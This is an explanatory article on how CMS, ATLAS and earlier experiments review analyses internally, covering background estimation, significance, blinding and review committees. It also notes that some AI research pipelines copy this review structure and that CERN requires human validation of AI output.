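# Internal review in large particle physics collaborations, and its use as a model for teams of AI research agents

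## What is being reviewed, and why do physicists check it before anyone outside sees it?

In particle physics, internal review means that members of an experiment check one another's results before releasing them. Large collaborations, groups of hundreds or thousands of physicists who run one experiment and sign its papers together, have made this checking a formal procedure with fixed stages. Two of the largest, ATLAS and CMS, are named after their detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The LHC collides beams of protons in an underground ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some developers of AI research systems now copy the review procedure by having one set of AI agents review the work of another.

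Reviewers check an analysis, which is a single study of the collaboration's data, either to measure something or to search for something new. A small team, from a few members to a few dozen, carries out each analysis.

### From collisions to a number

An ATLAS search shows the steps. *Search for Lorentz-boosted di-τ resonances produced in association with top quark pairs* (2026) reports a search for an unknown particle that is produced with a pair of top quarks and decays into two tau leptons, heavy relatives of the electron. "Lorentz-boosted" means that the particle moves so fast that its two taus fly off close together.

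The data come from particle collisions, which occur about a billion times per second inside ATLAS or CMS. The experiment can store up to a thousand of these per second (Junk and Lyons, 2021, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*). An automatic filter, the trigger, chooses which collisions ("events") to store, and the rest are permanently lost. Software then reconstructs each stored event, joining small energy deposits into the tracks of particles. The software relies on calibrations that dedicated groups prepare for the whole collaboration.

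The team then selects events, keeping only those with the features it wants. A first requirement can be as simple as one muon and one electron of opposite charge, and machine-learning classifiers usually follow. Some events from ordinary, well-understood processes also pass the selection. Physicists call these events background, and a search depends on an accurate estimate of how many to expect. For the di-tau search, one important background is the production of top quark pairs with no new particle involved.

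The estimate starts from simulation because no formula predicts the detector's readings directly from the theory. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, describe the steps a collider simulation has to reproduce: the initial collision, the shower of further particles, their binding into composite particles and the detector's response. Each step involves chance. Fully simulating one event takes one to ten seconds of computing time, and a thorough analysis may need billions of events. An error in the simulation can affect the whole analysis and lead to a false discovery.

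Control regions remove part of that risk. A control region is a part of the data with little or no signal. The signal region is the part where the effect sought would appear. The team counts real events in the control region and scales the simulation until it agrees with them. Where one background dominates, the arithmetic is roughly this:

expected background in signal region = observed events in control region × (simulated events in signal region ÷ simulated events in control region)

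If the simulation overstates the background by 20 per cent everywhere, the error cancels in the ratio, but an error in the ratio itself remains. Teams therefore also set aside validation regions, which resemble the signal region but should contain little signal, and test the background estimate on real data there. An ATLAS thesis, *Search for electroweak production of supersymmetric particles in compressed mass spectra* (2022), describes this three-way division as the basis of a search.

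The di-tau team counted 2,511 events in its control region. After the fit, the expected number was also 2,511, with an uncertainty of 50, but this match proves little because the fit adjusts the top-quark background until the two agree. The validation and signal regions were the real test of the estimate. Using the control region alone, it agreed with the data to within one standard deviation in all of them. In a further fit to the control and signal regions together, the team expected 51 ± 6 events in the signal region and observed 51, so it found no sign of a new particle.

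Those ± signs mark two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance. A count of N random events typically fluctuates by about √N, which is about 50 for 2,511 events. Systematic uncertainty comes from imperfect knowledge of the detector, the simulation or the method. If the detector reads every energy slightly too high, repeating the measurement will not reveal the error, because every repetition is shifted the same way. Junk and Lyons consider the worst systematic errors to be those that physicists neglect or wrongly dismiss. An analysis cannot account for a source of error that nobody thought of, which is one reason to have other people read it.

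The last step is the statistical fit, which combines the counts from all regions in one function, the likelihood:

L(μ, θ) = ∏ᵢ Poisson(nᵢ | μ·sᵢ(θ) + bᵢ(θ)) × C(θ)

Here nᵢ is the number of events observed in region i, bᵢ is the expected background and sᵢ is the signal that the theory predicts. The physicists want to measure the signal strength μ, which is 0 if there is no signal and 1 if the signal is exactly as large as predicted. Each systematic uncertainty enters as a nuisance parameter θ, an extra unknown that can shift the expected counts. The factor C(θ) lowers the likelihood as θ moves away from the value estimated from separate calibration measurements. The team finds the values of μ and θ that make the observed counts most probable. It then publishes μ with its uncertainty or, if there is no excess, an upper limit, which is the largest signal compatible with the data, usually at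 95 per cent confidence.

### Significance and blinding

When the signal region holds more events than expected, physicists calculate the p-value, which is the probability that background alone would fluctuate at least as far as the data did. They customarily convert it into standard deviations of a bell curve, written σ ("sigma"). A collaboration can describe an excess as "evidence" at 3σ, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00135, or 1 in 740. To claim a "discovery", it needs 5σ, a probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 3.5 million.

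A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no new particle. It is easy to misread as the probability that there is no new particle. Junk and Lyons illustrate the difference with an example from Lyons's granddaughter: perhaps half of all murderers eat toast for breakfast, but very few people who eat toast for breakfast are murderers.

Small excesses are common. In another ATLAS search, *Search for charginos and neutralinos with B-L R-parity violating decays* (2026), the largest was four events in a bin where the team had predicted 1.24 ± 0.76. Another bin had no events, against a prediction of 2.58. If the true average in the first bin is 1.24, chance gives four or more events about 4 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty on the prediction makes such a count even less surprising. The team also searched many bins, which made it more likely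 that at least one would show an excess this unusual by chance. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. The local p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a fluctuation at least as extreme at one given place, and the global p-value is the probability that it would do so anywhere in the range searched. The global p-value is always larger.

Evidence for the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass, reached 5σ in 2012. *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (CMS Collaboration, 2012) reported a local significance of 4.1σ in decays to two photons, 3.2σ in decays to four leptons (electrons or muons), and 5.0σ for all five decay modes combined. Such a claim can rest partly on very few events. The longer CMS paper, *Observation of a new boson with mass near 125 GeV* (2013), reported nine events in the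 four-lepton signal region, which it defined as masses from 121.5 to 130.5 GeV (a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV).

Weaker hints often disappear. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both presented an excess of photon pairs at 750 GeV, with significances of only 2σ and 1.6σ according to CERN Courier's *A decade in LHC publications* (2021). Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the excess, but by August 2016 it had disappeared as more data came in.

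The 5σ rule protects against chance but little else. Junk and Lyons point out that a systematic error not covered by the stated uncertainties can produce a false discovery at any level of significance. Once an excess passes 5σ, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and physicists have to ask whether somebody made a mistake. Statistics cannot settle that question, so people have to go through the work.

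A team that can see its result while it is still adjusting the event selection will tend, without any dishonesty, to prefer choices that make the signal bigger, and its p-value will come out too small. Blinding guards against this from the start by hiding the decisive data, or the decisive number, while the team develops its method. Unblinding is revealing it once the method is fixed. In the 2012 Higgs search, CMS formally approved and fixed its selection procedures before its physicists examined the signal region. It had followed "similar but less formal procedures" for the previous round of Higgs papers. Physicists have several ways of hiding data, and most leave the control regions open so that the team can still test its background estimate.

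### Why the checking happens inside

Journals send collaboration papers to anonymous referees, but only after the collaboration has done its own checking. The referees work from the paper, which leaves out most of what could be wrong. Reconstruction and calibration are so laborious that a collaboration usually does them once and shares the results among its members. Published plots often omit the correlations between uncertainties, which are needed to repeat the fit exactly. Junk and Lyons give two examples of errors that internal review often catches but outsiders working with the same data might miss: a calibration factor the team forgot to apply, and a selection it changed after looking at the data.

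Releasing data only partly helps outsiders check an analysis. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had AI agents analyse publicly released collider data. They found that the releases usually cover only a subset of the events and omit some of the inputs a full analysis needs, because the experiments themselves do not always track or document those inputs well. Rivalry also limits outside review, because the outsiders best equipped to judge a CMS analysis work on ATLAS, and the two collaborations keep their unfinished results from each other.

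No one can easily repeat the experiment either. The 750 GeV excess disappeared within eight months as more data came in, but the LHC will produce no new collision data for some years. Its last proton collisions took place on 16 May 2026, and it has since closed for a four-year upgrade (CERN Courier, *The LHC completes its third run*, 2026). CMS will next record collisions in 2030, with a very different detector (CMS, 2026). Papers will keep appearing in the meantime. The LHC experiments have produced about 4,500 so far (Pralavorio, *Final collisions, new horizons*, 2026), and physicists expect to go on analysing the recorded data well into the 2030s. ATLAS and CMS can check each other's results, since they study collisions from the same beams with differently built detectors, but if both rely on the same theoretical prediction, they can share its errors.

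Physicists themselves give the author list as a reason for internal review. CMS's *Collaboration* page gives over 6,000 members from 286 institutes, and ATLAS's *The Collaboration* page gives over 5,500 members and 3,000 scientific authors. Not every member signs, because the totals include engineers, technicians and administrative staff. CMS (2022) estimated that a typical physics paper carried about 2,100 signatures. The record is 5,154, on a 2015 joint ATLAS and CMS paper about the mass of the Higgs boson.

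Almost none of these people worked on the particular analysis. Under the rules CMS described in 2011, members began signing papers one year after they joined and stopped one year after they left, whatever they had worked on. Every member had the right and the duty to contribute to each paper. The same account mentions heated arguments at review meetings, and suggests that people question their colleagues hard because they expect any paper with their name on it to be "watertight".

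Junk and Lyons similarly suggest that long author lists are one reason for the field's extreme caution, since someone who spent years building a detector does not want that work to support a claim that later proves wrong. Consistent with this, physicists demand 5σ to announce a new particle but accept a 5 or 10 per cent chance of error when ruling one out, because a false exclusion causes little embarrassment. An author who remains unconvinced by a paper can ask to be removed from its author list, though collaborations very rarely fail to reach consensus.

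Collective authorship gives thousands of people in the LHC collaborations a reason to want each paper checked, but the collaborations publish too much for every member to read everything. They therefore assign the reading by giving each institution a quota of papers that its members must read and comment on.

Builders of AI agent pipelines have the same need. An agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools such as a code interpreter, and an agent pipeline is a chain of agents that carries a task from a short instruction to a finished report. Moreno and colleagues' pipeline takes roughly ten hours to produce a complete analysis, and they expect "human review bandwidth" to become one of the limits on research. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can check whether an agent's argument is valid, but Grosso and colleagues note that physics analysis has no equivalent, since its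 correctness is a matter of probability and often becomes clear only in hindsight. Moreno and colleagues therefore modelled their pipeline on the collaborations, with agents reviewing each stage and a human deciding whether to unblind.

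## What steps does a result pass through at CMS and at ATLAS?

Before releasing a result, CMS and ATLAS both show it first to physicists who work on related topics, then to a small committee from outside the analysis team, and finally to everyone who will sign the paper. They differ in who appoints the committee, how often the whole collaboration reads the draft, and who gives final approval. Both keep their detailed rules on internal web pages and revise them occasionally. The public descriptions date from different years, and those of CMS differ on when it appoints its committee.

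Under its constitution (CMS, 2015), CMS approves a result separately from the paper that reports it. The Physics Coordinators steer "physics approval" of the result, and the Publications Committee steers "publication approval" of the paper. One small committee, the Analysis Review Committee (ARC), takes part in both. CMS must approve anything that uses its raw data or software before that material leaves the collaboration, so conference slides and plots need approval as well as papers.

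### From proposal to pre-approval at CMS

An analysis starts in a working group, which covers a subject such as the Higgs boson or the top quark. Under the rules that CMS described in 2011, the team presents a proposal to the group's conveners, the physicists who coordinate its work and decide whether the analysis goes ahead. If they approve it, the topic goes into the CMS Analysis Database. Any member can use the database's interface, CADI, to see who is working on what, and newcomers are welcome to join. The 2015 CMS constitution requires the Spokesperson (the elected head of the collaboration), the Physics Coordinators and the chair of the Publications Committee to ensure that every member has the chance to take part at every stage.

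The team then does the analysis and reports on it at working-group meetings, sometimes for years. Along the way it writes a long, technical analysis note for internal use and a public version called the Physics Analysis Summary (PAS).

When the conveners are satisfied with the team's progress, they schedule a pre-approval meeting. A CMS physicist from the University of Nebraska explained in Fermilab's *The ICHEP race condition* (2016) that the team had to leave the analysis and its documents unchanged for a full week before the meeting, so that colleagues had time to read them and ask questions. The requirement was similar in 2011, when the team had to make the analysis available to all members at least a week ahead.

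At the meeting, one member of the team presents the work and colleagues question it. If they judge the measurement good enough, it is "pre-approved" and on course for release. Otherwise, the team goes back to work and may not have the result ready for the conference it was aiming for.

### The Analysis Review Committee

An ARC typically had three members in 2011. The Physics Coordinator and the chair of the Publications Committee chose them. They often asked senior physicists for names, because it was hard to find people with the right skills for each topic. Under the 2015 constitution, the same two officeholders jointly appoint each ARC, which should include a member of the Publications Committee if possible.

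Descriptions differ on when the ARC becomes involved. In 2011, CMS said the ARC first became involved just before pre-approval. According to the 2016 account, CMS appointed the committee only after pre-approval. Around 2019, CMS physicist Tommaso Dorigo wrote on Science 2.0 that a team had to convince its reviewers before it could present the analysis for pre-approval. The constitution has no rule on the timing and refers to detailed procedures, which CMS expects to change with working conditions. CMS's public documents do not make clear which order applies in 2026.

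The order affects what the conveners know when they decide. If an ARC is already at work, they can hear from people outside the team who have read the analysis closely. Otherwise they have only their own group's opinion, and the outsiders arrive when the team already regards its method as finished. The difference may be small in practice, because even in 2011 the working group kept responsibility for the analysis until pre-approval, and the ARC took over only afterwards. SPRACE's *CMS Physics Analysis*, a guide that a Brazilian CMS group last revised in 2016, describes the ARC as following the analysis through the entire collaboration-wide approval process, which is consistent with either order.

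Members of the ARC act much like journal referees, except that they can read the internal documents and talk to the team. In 2016 they had at least two weeks to study the documentation, send questions and discuss the answers. They needed some expertise in the topic, but CMS did not expect them to repeat the analysis, so they relied heavily on the team's documentation. They also helped shape the public document.

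Once the ARC is satisfied, it gives a "green light" and the team can give its approval talk. This resembles the pre-approval talk but focuses more on what changed during the ARC's review, and the audience is sometimes wider. In 2011 CMS announced the talk two weeks ahead and froze the documents that day, so that discussion would take place before the meeting. By 2016 it froze them one week before the talk. Under the 2011 rules, the Physics Coordinator listened during the talk for points that needed more scrutiny, and the ARC then recommended either approval or more work. Some physics groups also kept the decisive data hidden until late in this sequence, so that their colleagues approved the procedure before anyone had seen its result.

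CMS can release a result as a PAS immediately after approval if a conference is near and the paper is not ready. The public may therefore see the result before most of the people who will sign the paper can comment on a draft.

### Collaboration-wide review and the final reading

In collaboration-wide review (CWR), every signatory can comment on the wording and physics of the draft paper. CMS can run this review alongside the approval process or after it. Approval is limited to members of CMS, but CWR also includes former members who still sign papers.

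Members receive an email with a link to the draft and a deadline. According to SPRACE, they post comments on CERN's document server, where they can also read others' comments and find the analysis notes and the names of the ARC members.

Besides these voluntary comments, each institution has a quota of drafts to review. CERN's own CMS team has a turn every four to six weeks, or roughly nine to thirteen times a year, according to its *CMG Journal Club procedure for institutional CWR reviews*. Hu (胡, 2024), in *CMS中国组2024年研究进展*, a talk about the Chinese groups in CMS, put the collaboration's output at about 100 papers in the year to October 2024. At that rate, even the CERN team formally reviews only about a tenth of the papers.

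For each review, the team leader finds two volunteers, typically a staff member and a fellow. They collect comments from the group, present the draft at a group meeting (preferably in the second week of the review), and write up the result. They sort the comments into Type A, mostly corrections of wording, and Type B, about the clarity of the analysis and the impact of the paper. The CERN team concentrates on Type B because authors already receive "tons" of Type A comments, many of which overlap or contradict one another.

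The team also has rules about tone. Reviewers write "we" instead of "you", since the paper belongs to all of them, and they suggest a fix with each complaint. They call a mistake "incorrect", never "wrong". A short review should at least cover the abstract, introduction, conclusion, plots and tables. A volunteer could follow all this advice without opening the analysis note, so an institutional review is likely to find only some kinds of error.

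Dorigo wrote that colleagues ask for anything from an extra comma to a complete overhaul of the statistical method. If the team and its reviewers cannot agree, the Publications Committee settles the matter and reports to the Collaboration Board, the governing body which represents the member institutions. The 2015 constitution also allows the Spokesperson and the chair of the Collaboration Board, in extraordinary cases, to tell a journal's editors that CMS does not endorse a paper.

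The last internal stage is the Final Reading. The team, the ARC and others go through the whole paper together, mainly to make it clear and consistent in style with other CMS papers. The Publications Committee then gives its approval, and the text is frozen and submitted to a journal. In 2011 CMS considered its scrutiny thorough enough that no journal would reject one of its papers, and reported that most were published without major changes. This record is weak evidence that the results are correct, because referees see only the paper.

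CERN's *EP publishing policy* also requires collaborations to notify the research director and the head of the experimental physics department at least a week before submitting a paper. These two can ask for more refereeing or put the paper on hold. If neither replies within a week, or within two working days for urgent papers, the collaboration can go ahead. CERN does not normally expect to add refereeing for large collaborations that review their own papers thoroughly, so this step is close to a formality for ATLAS and CMS.

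### An example: the search for three bosons

The 1,000th CMS paper, from 2020, went through all of these stages. Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment’s 1000th paper* tells its history through Hannsjörg Weber, a postdoctoral researcher at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory. Weber's team was looking for collisions that produce three W or Z bosons at once. These massive particles carry the weak nuclear force. The Standard Model, the established theory of particles, predicts such collisions, but nobody had observed them.

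The idea came up three years earlier, at a meeting of physicists from Fermilab and two Californian universities. The team studied the existing techniques, drew up a plan and presented it to the CMS subgroup responsible for that kind of physics. Weber remembers getting permission as the easy part. The first full analysis was not sensitive enough to see the process, so the team designed a new selection tool, which also had to pass CMS's quality control, and began working with a group at Northwestern University that was interested in the same physics. The search for three W bosons was still not sensitive enough, but the team published it in March 2019 as the 899th CMS paper.

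It then widened the search to every combination of W and Z bosons. Groups from the California Institute of Technology and the Laboratoire Leprince-Ringuet in France joined, and two of their graduate students built machine-learning tools to improve the search's sensitivity. After nine months the team was confident that it could detect the signal if it existed.

The conveners and then the ARC questioned the method over several rounds while the decisive data were still hidden, so Weber's reviewers had to judge whether it was sound without knowing whether it would produce a discovery. The team got permission to unblind only after this review, as in the 2012 Higgs search, and saw the signal a few hours later. The reviewers were strict, and according to Weber, colleagues are "extra stringent" when someone wants to claim a new finding.

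The team prepared for the next round by listing possible criticisms of its unblinded result. This helped it answer the ARC's questions quickly, but it was less prepared for collaboration-wide review. Comments from physicists who were not specialists in the Standard Model revealed a misleading way to interpret the results that the team had not considered. The team answered every comment and reworked the paper to rule out the misreading. After another month of review and the Final Reading, the Publications Committee submitted the paper to *Physical Review Letters* in June 2020. Weber counts four months of review in all.

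The specialists missed this problem because people who know a subject well tend to read an ambiguous result as it was meant, and CMS chooses ARC members for their knowledge of the subject. Readers from other fields lacked that knowledge, so they noticed the ambiguity. This is one favourable case, which the participants recounted for an article celebrating a milestone. The fault was in the presentation, and Weber does not mention any change to the measurement itself as a result of the collaboration-wide review.

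### Review against a deadline

The three-boson team could take the time it needed, but many analyses have to be ready for a particular conference. In 2016 the main one was the International Conference on High Energy Physics (ICHEP), which began in Chicago on 4 August. On 20 June Jim Olsen, one of the CMS physics coordinators, showed the collaboration this timetable:

- 24 June: freeze the analyses and their documents
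- 1 July: pre-approval
- 15 July: green light from the ARC
- 22 July: approval

Each interval equals the minimum that the 2016 rules allowed: one week of freeze, two weeks for the ARC and another week of freeze. A team whose reviewers found a serious problem had no spare time before the approval date. This schedule would not have worked under the 2011 rules, which required two weeks' notice and froze the documents on the day of the announcement. A team would have had to freeze them by 8 July, only halfway through the ARC's review.

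Most of the collision data for the conference also arrived late, while the reviews were under way, because the LHC was performing so well that summer. CMS had about 4 inverse femtobarns of data (a unit proportional to the number of collisions) ready for analysis at the first freeze, about 7 at the green light and about 12 in the final sample. Teams added roughly 40 per cent of their data after the ARC had finished its main review, in what CMS called "top-ups".

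Like blinding, this arrangement has the advantage that the team fixes its method before it sees the later data. It also has a risk, because new data need their own checks. Physicists have to make sure that no detector fault looks like a signal and correct the simulation to match the new conditions. The Nebraska physicist acknowledged that something could have gone wrong at any point as the new data came in.

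CMS presented about 40 new results based on the full dataset at the conference, and the same physicist described them all as fully reviewed. They did go through every stage, but there was very little time to review a large part of the data. CMS could have allowed more time only by leaving out its newest data, and its rival, ATLAS, was working towards the same conference.

### The stages at ATLAS

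ATLAS organises the process around the paper. *A continuous integration and web framework in support of the ATLAS Publication* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz et al., 2020) divides it into four phases, called Phase 0, Phase 1, Phase 2 and Submission. Conference notes and other documents go through some of these steps.

In Phase 0, ATLAS identifies the analysis team and the conveners who will oversee it, and the team states the main physics goals of the publication. The proposal then needs approval. A convener also requests an Editorial Board, the ATLAS counterpart of the ARC, and the chair of the Publication Committee appoints its members. All this happens before the team starts the first draft, so the point at which reviewers join is clearer than at CMS.

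The Editorial Board reviews the analysis and its documentation, enforces ATLAS policies, and decides whether the analysis is worth publishing in the form the team proposes. It can consult the chair of the Publication Committee on these decisions. The team and the conveners help decide whether the paper should be a short letter or a full article, and which journal it should go to.

In Phase 1, ATLAS checks the draft and circulates it to the whole collaboration. It then holds a paper approval meeting to discuss comments from members and the Editorial Board. In Phase 2, ATLAS circulates the revised draft again and closes the text to further editing at a closure meeting.

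Finally, the chair of the Publication Committee signs the paper, and then the ATLAS Spokesperson or a delegate makes a last review and signs it too. The Spokesperson is ultimately responsible for the scientific quality of the collaboration's results. Either signatory can presumably still hold up the paper, though the whole collaboration has already had two chances to object.

The second circulation is the clearest difference from CMS, which described a single collaboration-wide review in 2011. It lets commenters on the first draft see whether the team dealt with their points, and lets everyone check the changes for new mistakes. At CMS, the ARC, which stays with the paper until the Final Reading, is best placed to make these checks.

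In the Submission phase, the ATLAS Physics Office sends the paper to a journal and handles the correspondence. The team and the Editorial Board go through the referees' reports together and prepare a formal answer to every question. When the journal returns proofs, the editors usually have two days to read them.

### What the software checks

ATLAS manages its publication process through a web framework called FENCE, which represents the process as a state machine, a fixed set of steps with defined moves between them. At each step, the person responsible fills in a form and presses either "Save", to stay at that step, or "Proceed", to move to the next. Permission to do this depends on the person's role. Pressing "Proceed" stores the information, emails instructions to whoever is responsible for the next step and, where necessary, creates mailing lists or document repositories. For example,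 when the chair of the Publication Committee records the members of an Editorial Board, FENCE creates a mailing list for them and notifies them that they have been chosen.

ATLAS made Phase 0 a formal stage partly because of an unrelated software change. In 2017 CERN was retiring an old system for storing versions of documents, and ATLAS needed a regular way to create repositories in the new one at the start of each project. It used the change to start tracking the early tasks of an analysis too.

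A second set of programs checks the paper itself. Each time an editor saves a change to the repository, the software automatically checks that its own version is current, looks for errors in the formatting code, tests the draft against ATLAS's style rules and then confirms that the document compiles. It prepares the files for the journal only after a Physics Office officer accepts the editor's request to add the draft to a copy that only authorised people can alter. Before ATLAS introduced these tools, editors and officers did this work by email and sometimes made incorrect or conflicting changes.

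The most elaborate check is of the author list. An ATLAS paper has authors from about 200 institutes, and journals sometimes make mistakes when they typeset the list. Officers used to compare the lists by hand, but a program called the Proof Checker now extracts the text from the journal's proof and checks for missing authors, wrong affiliations and missing funding agencies. Spellings often differ slightly, so the program compares them using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions or substitutions that turns one word into another. The distance between "Maurizio" and "Fabrizio" is 2. The program still raises many false alarms, usually because accented letters are garbled during extraction, and an officer reviews its report.

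None of these checks covers the physics. A draft with a wrong background estimate would pass them all if the author list was right and the document compiled. FENCE can ensure that an authorised person has moved the paper to its next stage, but not that they read the draft carefully.

CMS is now moving its analysis database to FENCE, a decision it made after the system's success at ATLAS (Imran, Pfeiffer and colleagues, *Migration of CADI to Fence*, 2024). A 2025 paper of the same title describes the work on two parts, one for membership and authorship and one for the progress of analyses towards publication. The review stages seem to remain in place, since Hu's 2024 talk still lists the pre-approval talk and the approval talk among the leading roles in a CMS analysis.

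### Rules on AI

*General principles for the use of AI at CERN* applies to anyone who uses CERN's computing facilities, including members of CMS and ATLAS. It requires people to document when and how they use AI and how it contributes to particular tasks or decisions. People keep ultimate responsibility for the results, and a human must critically assess and validate what an AI system produces. The principles explicitly cover data analysis, coding assistants and document drafting. CERN adopted them after the approval of a CERN-wide AI strategy for 2026 to 2030.

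These broad principles allow a physicist to use an AI system to write analysis code or look for mistakes in a colleague's draft, provided that the physicist documents the use and a person validates the output. They do not specify how thorough the validation has to be, or whether an ARC member may give an analysis note to a language model and pass on the questions it generates.

Neither collaboration appears to have published a more specific rule on AI, though both may well have internal ones. ATLAS's public policy page, last revised in 2022, lists policies on data preservation, open access and work with outsiders, and ATLAS keeps other policies for members only. The *ATLAS PUB Notes* on CERN Document Server include three further policies from February 2026, on software openness and licensing, outsiders' access to data, and data preservation.

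People at CERN have also tried using AI to help with review. Álvarez-Cascos (2024), in *Enhanced AI LLM-Based Paper Reviewer for the CMS Experiment*, presented a project to train Llama 3.1, a small open language model with 8 billion parameters, on more than 1,300 CMS papers. The project aimed to speed up internal review, but it mostly addressed problems of style, such as inconsistent writing and authors ignoring the guidelines. The early results left "room for improvement", and models have advanced a lot since. ATLAS has an official assistant that helps members find information but has no formal part in approving results. Murnane (2025), in *chATLAS*, described it as a "front door" to decades of internal documentation.

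### CMS and ATLAS compared, and an older model

The table sets the two procedures side by side, with the year of each description.

| | CMS | ATLAS (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Conveners accept the proposal (2011) | Proposal approved in Phase 0 |
| Small committee | ARC, typically three people (2011) | Editorial Board |
| Appointed by | Physics Coordinators and Publications Committee chair (2015) | Publication Committee chair |
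| Committee formed | Before pre-approval (2011) or after it (2016) | In Phase 0, before the first draft |
| Main meetings | Pre-approval, approval talk, Final Reading (2011) | Approval meeting, closure meeting |
| Comments from all signatories | One collaboration-wide review (2011) | Two circulations |
| Minimum times | One-week freeze before each talk, two weeks for the ARC (2016) | None stated |
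| Last internal sign-off | Publications Committee (2011) | Spokesperson or delegate |
| Tracking software | CADI, moving to FENCE (2025) | FENCE |

Small review committees are older than the LHC. CDF, an experiment with several hundred members at Fermilab's Tevatron collider, called its reviewers "godparents". Carroll (2006), in *Experimental sociology*, quotes Dorigo, then a member of CDF, on the process. A result first went through three rounds of scrutiny at internal meetings, ending in a "blessing" that allowed the team to show it at conferences. Three godparents then began to examine the work in detail, and the paper usually took another six months to reach a journal.

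*Publishing in Large Collaborations*, written by Conway around 2009, describes the internal review of a CDF search for Higgs bosons. The godparents asked hard questions, some of which took weeks of further analysis to answer. During the review, the team discovered a minor software bug and repeated the final part of the analysis. The bug had made very little difference, but the result still needed a new "pre-blessing" and, two weeks later, a new blessing. The collaboration then had two weeks to comment on each draft, and another 48 hours after the final presentation.

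At CDF, a result could be public before its closest readers had started work. In every public description of the CMS procedure, by contrast, the ARC examines an analysis before the collaboration approves it for release, so a bug like the one Conway's team found would be more likely to be found while the result was still internal.

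## Who decides when the hidden data may be looked at?

At CMS and ATLAS, a team needs permission from the physicists reviewing its analysis before it can look at the data in its signal region. The reviewers give permission once the team has fixed its method and tested it on simulation and control regions. Public accounts are vague about which reviewer makes the final decision. Some other experiments have published more exact rules, and one of them, STAR, also arranged its data so that analysts could not easily look early.

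### How choosing a selection can create a signal

Suppose that no new particle exists and that an analyst can choose among 20 event selections, all equally reasonable. In each selection, chance pushes the number of events above or below the expected background. An analyst who picks one selection in advance has a 2.3 per cent chance of seeing an excess of 2σ or more, and on average sees no excess at all. Now suppose that the analyst looks at all 20 results and keeps the largest. If the fluctuations are independent, the odds change a great deal:

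chance of at least one 2σ excess = 1 − (1 − 0.0228)²⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

average size of the largest excess ≈ 1.9σ

Choosing among 20 selections raises the chance of reaching 3σ from 0.13 per cent to 2.7 per cent. A p-value calculated for the chosen selection alone would not account for the other 19.

Real selections overlap, which weakens the effect. An analyst who slightly tightens one requirement keeps most of the same events, so the old and new results largely fluctuate together. If all 20 selections have three quarters of their background events in common, the correlation between any two is 0.75. The average largest excess is then multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or one half, which reduces it to about 0.9σ. The chance of at least one 2σ excess falls to about 12 per cent, still five times the chance for a single selection.

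Roodman (2003), in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, pointed out that an analysis is often equally sensitive over a range of values for a selection requirement, so the analyst has to choose one arbitrarily. The choice still changes the result, typically by an amount within the statistical uncertainty, and an analyst who can see the change may favour one direction. In a search for a rare process, a team can also bias the result against a signal by adjusting its selection to remove a few events that look like background.

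Bias can also enter through the decision to stop checking. A team that gets the answer it expected may consider its work finished, while a team with a strange answer keeps looking for mistakes. Roodman suspected this kind of bias in a set of 14 measurements of the ratio between the lifetimes of two types of B meson, a short-lived particle containing a bottom quark. The measurements agreed so closely that chance would produce such good agreement only 1.5 per cent of the time. This is suggestive but not conclusive because, as Junk and Lyons note, physicists who overestimate their systematic uncertainties also produce results that agree too well.

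### Ways of hiding the answer

When searching for a known target, physicists usually hide the signal region, where the signal would appear. Roodman traces this method to a search for a kaon (a particle containing a strange quark) decaying into a muon and an electron, which was not expected under the Standard Model. The experiment was sensitive enough to detect one such decay in 10¹¹. Any signal would have appeared inside a small box on a plot of two measured quantities, and the physicists hid the contents of the box until they had finished the analysis. Teams generally make the box somewhat larger than the final signal region so they can adjust the region's edges without seeing the data near them.

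A precise measurement has no separate region to close, because every event contributes to the answer. Physicists can instead add a secret number to the result. KTeV, a kaon experiment at Fermilab, did this when it measured ε′/ε, a small quantity that describes one difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter. Its fitting program displayed only

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × ε′/ε + C

where the program chose both the sign and the constant C at random. With the constant alone, the physicists would not have known the answer, but they would have seen which way it moved whenever they changed something. The random sign hid the direction too. KTeV removed both only a week before it announced the result.

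A plot can reveal a result even when the number is hidden. The BaBar experiment, at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in California, was looking for a difference between the decay times of B mesons and their antiparticles, and anyone who saw the two curves side by side could estimate its size. BaBar therefore reversed one of the curves and shifted both by a secret amount. Its physicists could not draw their fit over the data, since the smooth line would have revealed the difference, so they plotted only the gaps between the fit and the data. They later found that they could simply plot both kinds of meson together.

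Teams can also develop the whole method on simulated data. *Search for a Heavy-philic W' Boson using Proton-Proton Collisions* (2025) describes an ATLAS search that used a neural network to separate signal from background. The team chose the event selection and the network's design and settings using simulation and an "Asimov" dataset, an artificial dataset in which every count equals its predicted value. They also hid the network's output for real events in the two signal regions, but kept the control region for top quark pairs, the main background, open throughout.

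A team that relies on simulation alone may miss a background in the real data that nobody thought of. Junk and Lyons describe a compromise in which the team opens a small part of the real data, tunes its method on that part, and then freezes the method for the rest. To claim a fully blind result, it must leave the opened part out of the final analysis. If reviewers discover that a team has tuned its selection to enlarge its result, the team must likewise discard the data it used and find more. Roodman notes that physicists can disagree about how much to open, because a very small sample may not show the problems and a very large one defeats the purpose of hiding the data. He also mentions a method that needs no hidden region. Someone mixes an unknown number of simulated events into the real data and removes them at the end.

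None of these methods suits every analysis. A search for a new particle of unknown mass has no obvious region to hide, although Roodman thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias. According to Junk and Lyons, hiding a region also relies on members' good faith not to look, and one team's control region is sometimes another team's signal region.

Blind analysis is much older than the LHC. In the early 1930s the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. To calculate it, he needed the exact angle between the electron source and the detector in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to choose an angle somewhere near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish.

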